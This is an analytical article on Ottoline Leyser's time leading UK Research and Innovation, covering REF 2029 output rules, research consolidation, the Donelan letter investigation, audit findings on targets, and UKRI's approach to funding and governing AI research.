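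This was a little too strong. In NERC's new scheme, 17% of women and 19% of men succeeded. Women also had lower success rates in New Horizons and the schemes UKRI compared it with, and NERC noted that the differences it found were in the same direction across UKRI as a whole. The differences were small, though, and NERC's were not statistically significant.

She was right that fewer women than men apply, as women made up 27% of applicants to the NERC scheme. Women holding back does not fully explain this. NERC limits how many applications each institution can send, so most go through an internal selection first, and NERC's figures do not show who was rejected at that stage.

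### Separating people from their papers

Leyser's ideas could affect the most money through the REF, which guides about £2 billion of funding a year. In the 2014 exercise, a university could claim the work of anyone it employed on a set date, including work done elsewhere. This gave universities an incentive to recruit people with good papers just before that date. In 2021, if a researcher moved, both universities could claim the work.

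New rules in June 2025 separated outputs from individuals. As Coe explained, a university would submit work without listing its staff, and would have to show only a "substantive link" to the research. This usually means that it employed the author for at least a year, for at least a fifth of full-time hours, even if the author has since left. The rules set no minimum or maximum number of outputs per person.

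Grove wrote that Leyser first proposed this in her work for the Nuffield Council, but the idea is not in the 2014 report's recommendations or the 2015 article, although it fits their criticism of pressure on individuals. The government-commissioned Stern review of 2016 also argued that outputs should stay with the university when a researcher moves.

Critics said the change would weaken universities' reasons to hire early-career researchers and people on fixed-term contracts. A department could fill its submission with the work of a few established professors, and could no longer submit good papers that a new lecturer had written in a previous job. Supporters replied that universities would still want more good research, and would now have to support the people doing it instead of hiring people for their past work. Leyser defended the change as a way to make universities more varied, but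 that does not really address the objection about careers.

Vallance paused the exercise in September 2025, after Leyser left. It resumed in December with some concessions. REF 2029, the team that runs it, kept outputs separate from individuals but brought back a recommended maximum of five per researcher. Helen Cross, in *Clear and collaborative REF 2029*, wrote that universities had asked for "guardrails". Universities can exceed the limit if they explain why. The funding bodies also let researchers take books and other long projects with them for five years. The limit makes it harder for a department to rely on a few star researchers, but there is no minimum, so it can still leave out its newest staff.

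The funding bodies also renamed the assessment's research culture section from "People, Culture and Environment" to "Strategy, People and Research Environment". It carries 20% of the marks, while the share for outputs has risen to 55%. Cross insisted that culture was still being assessed.

The final guidance came out on 11 November 2026, with submissions due in November 2028. Greg Walker, who chairs the arts and humanities panel, confirmed in the announcement from REF 2029 (2026) that the guidance still separates individuals from the assessment. Universities still have to prove their link to each piece of work, and Angharad Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, thought any reduction in their workload might be marginal. The guidance and panel criteria run to about 531 pages. Stroobants and Theunissen (2026), in *In the final REF guidance, the devil is not in the detail*, questioned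 whether the grading criteria for the research environment would reward the learning and reflection that the guidance asks for.

Leyser got much of what she wanted for individuals, but less for universities. Research England considered a "multi-track" REF, which might have let universities compete in different ways, but dropped it. Instead, all four main panels have agreed on shared definitions of quality. The REF team believes these will recognise a wider range of work. They may, but universities will still compete on the same terms.

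### Fewer departments

Leyser's most unpopular conclusion was that some "consolidation" of university research is inevitable and "will not necessarily be a huge negative" for the country. She told MPs that universities had used the surplus from teaching overseas students to expand their research, and that this income was falling, partly because of changes to visa rules. A university spread across many subjects might do better to concentrate on a few. When Onwurah asked whether this meant fewer departments, Leyser replied, "Potentially, or within departments."

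She objected that each university was deciding on cuts alone and that nobody was checking whether the country was about to lose something it needed. She wanted the science and education departments to coordinate, and competition rules to change so that universities could discuss their teaching plans with each other.

Grove reported that her remarks alarmed many people in universities. An academic commenting anonymously on Times Higher Education's *Ministers ‘have a role in research consolidation’, says UKRI boss* (2025) feared that money would go to a few large teams with time to lobby for it, at the expense of original researchers who also carry a full teaching load. Leyser told Grove that she did not want to concentrate research in a few universities and that universities should remain free to spend their money as they chose. But she did not explain how the government could coordinate cuts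 without limiting that freedom, or what would prevent the survivors everywhere from being the strongest departments.

Two readers of Grove's interview complained that she had said all this rather late. That is a bit unfair, because she had been making the basic argument since 2014 and major changes to the REF have to wait for the next exercise. Still, UKRI itself provided the block grants that rewarded expansion, through Research England.

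### Research by the public

Leyser also wants people outside universities to have a say in research. She told MPs that science and technology are "not about clever people over there doing things to you". She cited work by the Campaign for Science and Engineering that found people care most about what research does for the place where they live.

UKRI therefore started a programme with the Young Foundation that puts community organisations in charge of money for local research. The organisations choose the subject, such as the local environment or how to encourage people to stay in education longer. Leyser mentioned the programme only briefly and gave no results. Onwurah, whose committee scrutinises UKRI, had not heard of it and asked her to send the details in writing.

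## What did she do at UKRI, and how was it judged?

Leyser took charge of UKRI at the end of June 2020, shortly after its best-known contribution to fighting Covid-19. UKRI had part-funded the trial that found the first effective treatment for the disease earlier that month, according to *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

Her own plans were about how UKRI worked. She thought Britain could never spend as much on research as the United States or China, so it had to be better at connecting disciplines with each other and with business and government. The merger that created UKRI had not yet achieved this.

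### Nine parts without a tenth

Leyser told the House of Lords Science and Technology Select Committee that she saw UKRI as its nine parts, whose heads could choose to act alone, in twos and threes, or all together (*Valedictory session with former CEO of UK Research and Innovation*, 2025). She rejected the view, held by many people inside and outside UKRI, that it was a tenth body that sat above the other nine and told them what to do.

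This preserved each council's knowledge of its own field, but it meant nobody was forcing the councils to cooperate. A council has little reason to join in if it could otherwise keep the money in its own budget.

One result Leyser often mentioned was an open grant scheme for research that does not fit into any single council. Applicants choose the subject, and the Metascience Unit studies the scheme as it runs. The scheme addressed a real problem. Sir David Grant, a former vice-chancellor of Cardiff University who reviewed UKRI for the government in 2022, told the Public Accounts Committee in June 2025 that he had found it "desperately difficult" to do interdisciplinary research across the organisation. Leyser told the same hearing that the projects might produce nothing or might be transformative, and it was too early to say which.

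The councils also combined some of their PhD funding. UKRI put more than £500 million into new Doctoral Landscape awards, which support about 4,700 students in engineering, the physical sciences, biology and environmental science. The councils had joint programmes on quantum technology and AI too. Innovate UK began investing in companies alongside venture capital firms, which could rely partly on its expert reviewers to judge whether an invention was any good.

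Progress on computer systems was much slower. Grant had found that the councils' systems could not exchange information and that staff did a surprising amount of work on paper or in spreadsheets. He thought some of UKRI's bureaucracy existed because people did not trust the data. On 5 June 2025, a few weeks before Leyser left, UKRI was still keeping its accounts in nine ledgers, and it moved to a single one right at the end of her term. When MPs asked her what she wished she had done better, she named the computer systems. Grant said that June that UKRI was not yet a modern, joined-up organisation but was "nearly there".

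### The case against ring-fencing

When ministers want something new from research, they often create a separate fund for it. Leyser thinks this is bureaucratic and wasteful, because a good project can serve several purposes. Her example was training people to work in clean energy in the north-east of England. This can improve skills, help cut emissions and support the local economy, but a fund for only one of those aims might turn it down or pay for only part of it.

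The 2021 cuts to overseas aid show how much trouble a ring-fence can cause. The government caps aid spending at a percentage of national income, and the cap covers everything that counts as aid, so when the government suddenly lowered it, UKRI could not make up the difference from its other budgets. Leyser told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this was "heartbreaking", because UKRI had spent years building trust with researchers in poorer countries and now faced stopping projects halfway through. Almost all the projects continued with help from universities, but many were smaller or slower than planned.

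UKRI has since tried to mix aid with other money. Steve Race, a Labour MP, pointed out that researchers had told the committee that only aid money allowed a truly joint programme, since in other schemes the foreign partner usually had to find its own funding. Leyser replied that UKRI could sometimes pay partners abroad, but needed a reason based on British interests.

International work also became easier when Britain rejoined Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme. Clare College's *Ottoline Leyser (Fellow) reflects on her tenure as Chief Executive* (2025) lists this among the events she led UKRI through, though the agreement was up to ministers and the EU.

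Leyser won more freedom to move money between budget lines. The best evidence that UKRI could redirect its spending is a set of regional figures she gave MPs. Over the latest spending review period, about £1 billion extra went outside the Greater South East (London and the regions around it, including Oxford and Cambridge) and about £0.5 billion extra went inside it. More of UKRI's money now goes outside the Greater South East than inside. Nearly two-thirds of the UK's population lives outside it, so two-thirds of the new money was a fair share, but the Greater South East probably still gets considerably more per person.

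The main difficulty with her case is accountability. If one grant counts towards three goals, the spending on each goal adds up to more than the total, and it is hard for a minister to tell whether UKRI has kept a promise. Leyser's solution was better data, which would show ministers where the money went and so make them less inclined to ring-fence it. For most of her term UKRI did not have that data. She also relied on a ring-fence herself for the cross-council scheme, which had what she called "a specific pot of money", presumably because no single council would have seen it as its job to pay.

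### The Donelan letter

On 26 October 2023, Research England named the members of a new advisory group on equality, diversity and inclusion. Two days later Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, published a letter to Leyser on X, accusing members of sharing extremist views about the war between Israel and Hamas. She wrote that her "strong preference" was for Leyser to close the group immediately and investigate, according to Research Professional News' *Investigation finds no grounds for science secretary’s request to shut down*.

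Donelan criticised two academics in particular. Kate Sang of Heriot-Watt University had shared a Guardian article about a crackdown on support for Hamas in Britain and called it "disturbing". Kamna Patel of University College London, who chaired the group, had drawn attention to a post that condemned violence on both sides but referred to Israel's "genocide and apartheid".

Leyser (2023) said in her reply of 30 October that she was "deeply concerned" and had suspended the group while UKRI investigated, but she did not close it. Several academics resigned from other UKRI posts in protest.

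The investigation took about four months. According to UKRI's *Outcome of investigation*, the board found no breach of the group's terms, no public evidence of support for a banned organisation and no reason to remove anyone. It invited the group to resume work. On 5 March 2024 Donelan withdrew her concerns about Sang's post and accepted that Sang was not an extremist, according to Times Higher Education's *Science secretary pays damages to professor over extremism claims* (2024). Her department paid Sang £15,000 in damages, without Donelan admitting liability. The investigation cost another £23,280, not counting staff time, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI investigation of Donelan claims cost taxpayers another £23K* (2024).

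Opinions of Leyser's part in this differ. Sang said she would have explained her post if anyone had asked her. Patel resigned in June 2024. In her letter, printed in Times Higher Education's *UKRI panel chair resigns over handling of Donelan accusations* (2024), she complained that UKRI had never told her exactly what she was accused of and had tried to appease a minister. Jessica Corner, the head of Research England, replied that it had been essential to follow good governance, but accepted that UKRI needed to rebuild trust. Yaqoob was more sympathetic to Leyser in *Minister’s attack has backfired, but the attitudes that drove it remain widespread*, arguing that Leyser could not ignore a minister, that she had refused the demand to disband the group, and that the clear result had vindicated its members.

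Yaqoob is right that Leyser resisted the most important demand, but UKRI did not need to suspend the group to investigate it. The posts were few and public, so UKRI could have read them and spoken to the two women before deciding whether there was anything to investigate.

### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office published its report in May 2025. In 2023–24 UKRI had a budget of £9.6 billion and assessed 28,866 applications for competitive grants. The auditors did not try to judge UKRI's overall effectiveness, but they thought UKRI and its predecessors had helped build a research system with a strong international reputation. They also praised UKRI's evaluations of individual programmes.

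Their main criticism was that nobody had defined what UKRI was supposed to achieve. The government gave it ten objectives in 2018, and Leyser's five-year strategy of 2022 had six more on similar subjects. None was specific, measurable or tied to a date. This was partly the fault of the government, which had not updated UKRI's formal role for seven years. Between 2021 and 2024, thirteen departments also set out expectations of UKRI in 105 policy papers, and no one had ranked these expectations or put them in a single list.

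The auditors also found that UKRI did not routinely track which strategic areas its councils were planning to fund. Gaps in the data made about 15% of grants hard to analyse by subject. The counter-fraud team was short of staff and had a backlog of cases. In 2023–24 it identified £4.6 million of fraud and recovered £80,000. The amount identified was tiny compared with the £6 billion UKRI spent on grants that year, but that is not very reassuring given the backlog.

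Leyser was very interested in research culture, but at the Public Accounts Committee's hearing in June an MP told her that only 40% of UKRI's staff felt encouraged to speak up about serious risks. She said that staff were confident about speaking up within their own teams but less so about problems elsewhere in the organisation, and agreed that the figure had to rise.

The committee published its own report that July. It wanted UKRI to adopt six to ten targets in areas such as private investment, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI needs targets on start-ups and private R&D spending, say MPs* (2025). UKRI was using an internal scorecard of 100 measures, which it shared only with DSIT. The MPs also said that it was unclear where UKRI's money went, that UKRI did not yet have the IT of a modern organisation and that its approach to risk was hard to understand. The government accepted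 all six of the committee's recommendations, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*.

### Her reply

Leyser thought it was a mistake to set such targets for UKRI as a whole. The results people care about, such as better jobs or a more productive health service, take many years and have many causes. If the economy grows in five years' time, UKRI will not be able to prove that it was responsible. Targets work much better for a single project, such as a new laboratory, which can have an opening date and an expected number of users. No equally good number measures whether the whole country has the right laboratories.

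Leyser cited a UKRI fund for research with industry as an example of a target going wrong. UKRI measured the fund's success by how much money companies put in at the start. The fund easily beat its target, but small firms could not afford to pay up front, so the target favoured large ones and UKRI had to change it.

Lord Stern, an economist on the Lords committee, agreed that very specific goals can trivialise difficult questions. But George Freeman, a former science minister, recalled that trying to agree priorities with Leyser had been "like chasing a bar of soap around the bath". When he asked whether the public could see the scorecard online, she said she did not think so, though UKRI's finance chief, Siobhan Peters, said some of it appeared in the annual report.

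Leyser's example is a strong argument against judging UKRI by one number, but a weaker one against the committee's proposal of six to ten targets, because people would be more likely to notice if UKRI improved one at the expense of the rest. Publishing the scorecard would have answered part of the criticism with little effort. Sarah Munby, then DSIT's most senior official, accepted that UKRI needed more measurable objectives and that setting them was her department's job.

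Leyser told MPs that about 80% of the new companies UKRI supports are still active after five years, against 40% nationally, and that researchers cite UKRI-funded papers more often than other British papers. Both comparisons favour UKRI because it chooses the companies and researchers it thinks most likely to succeed. When Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, asked for a product or company that people might recognise, she mentioned a driverless vehicle firm without naming it and admitted that she could not remember her case studies.

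### Risk and the comparison with ARIA

UKRI's official policy is to fund high-risk research where the rewards could be high. The auditors found that some staff who influence funding decisions did not clearly understand this policy. Grant pointed out that the sample was very small, with 14 people in focus groups and 22 answering a survey.

Freeman asked Leyser for a risky project that UKRI was proud of. She first gave her own work on auxin, which BBSRC had funded when the methods were extremely difficult. When he pressed her for a current example, she chose the cross-council scheme. She thought UKRI should fund a mixture of research rather than have a separate high-risk programme, because a breakthrough is of limited use unless others do the safer work that builds on it.

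The government has a separate body for unusually risky research, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Leyser explained that ARIA gives one expert much of the responsibility for choosing projects, whereas UKRI usually relies on reviewers and panels. She thought both methods had their uses. Munby argued that very large organisations find it hard to become agile and bold, so governments sometimes have to build a new institution to get a different culture. If Munby is right, it is a little unfair to criticise UKRI for not being more like ARIA, but Leyser may also have been limited in what she could achieve by connecting the parts of one big funder.

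### AI

In June 2025 Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked whether the money for the government's AI action plan would come out of UKRI's budget. Leyser said it "doesn't quite work in that way". DSIT first decides which parts of the plan it wants UKRI to carry out, then gives it a budget to match. She expected UKRI to do a significant share of the work, including much of the training, and to receive the money for it, but DSIT had not yet divided up its budget. This way of funding the work may make little difference to researchers in other fields, because if DSIT's total budget is fixed, whatever it spends on AI is no longer available for them.

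Allison Gardner, the Labour MP who had questioned Leyser about women's funding, asked how UKRI made sure that the AI projects it funded were ethical and well governed. Leyser said that reviewers and panels have to consider ethics and security in every application, and that UKRI has paid for national programmes that help researchers and companies deal with the ethics of AI. Applicants must explain their methods, but they are not specifically required to declare that a project uses AI. Leyser opposed a single set of rules because AI that helps to treat patients raises very different problems from AI that sorts groceries.

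Gardner was more worried about later stages. She had seen health projects reach a trial and then stall because nobody had planned how to monitor the system once hospitals were using it. Most of her experience was with a different funder, the National Institute for Health and Care Research, so it does not show how common the problem was at UKRI. But Leyser's answer did not fully address this concern. Leyser said that those who deploy a system should build in ethical checks, and that UKRI could not be responsible for how, for example, the pension system used AI. It also could not insist that projects be ready for use, because regulators had not yet defined what that meant in each sector.

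This places a lot of weight on the first assessment, because UKRI has about 20,000 projects running at once, asks for reports once a year and very rarely stops one midway. Gardner suggested that application forms should prompt people to think about bias, standards and monitoring after deployment. Leyser replied that the existing process already covered ethics. But applicants could have answered a few extra questions differently for hospitals and grocery warehouses, so the questions would not have been the blanket rules she objected to.

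Leyser also answered that UKRI could fund basic research into AI whose decisions are easier to explain, and therefore easier to check. When Gardner asked what "sovereign AI" meant, Leyser said she would have to get back to her. Onwurah reassured Leyser that Vallance had not been able to answer fully either.

AI was also changing grant applications. Tom Adeyoola, the new head of Innovate UK, told the Lords that its application process needed rebuilding "from the ground up" because AI could overwhelm it. Leyser thought the research councils were less at risk, since they can check what an academic has done before, while Innovate UK deals with thousands of small firms. She did not object to applicants using AI to help them write, or even to devise better experiments than they could themselves. But UKRI bans reviewers from using it to write their reviews, partly to keep applications confidential,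 and she insisted that people must decide which research to fund.

### Leaving UKRI

Leyser announced in January 2024, during the investigation into the advisory group, that she would not seek a second term. Research Professional News' *Fears raised that ministerial oversight played into research agency chief executive* reported that research leaders praised her record, but some worried about how much ministers were directing UKRI and wondered whether this had influenced her decision. Her secondment had always been for five years, and she stayed until it ended in June 2025.

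Her successor was Sir Ian Chapman, a fusion scientist who ran the UK Atomic Energy Authority and already sat on UKRI's board. He told a House of Commons committee that his appointment dated from August 2025. According to UKRI's *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025*, Peters served in the meantime as interim accounting officer, the person who answers to Parliament for how an organisation spends public money. Leyser returned to Cambridge and her plant research.

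When the Lords asked Leyser what Chapman should concentrate on, she was reluctant to tell him what to do, but named data. He inherited the government's promises to the Public Accounts Committee, including measurable objectives and more support for the industries in the government's new industrial strategy. Leyser's strategy was called *Transforming Tomorrow Together*. The cover of UKRI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026), the first under Chapman, carries the motto "Advance knowledge, improve lives, drive growth".
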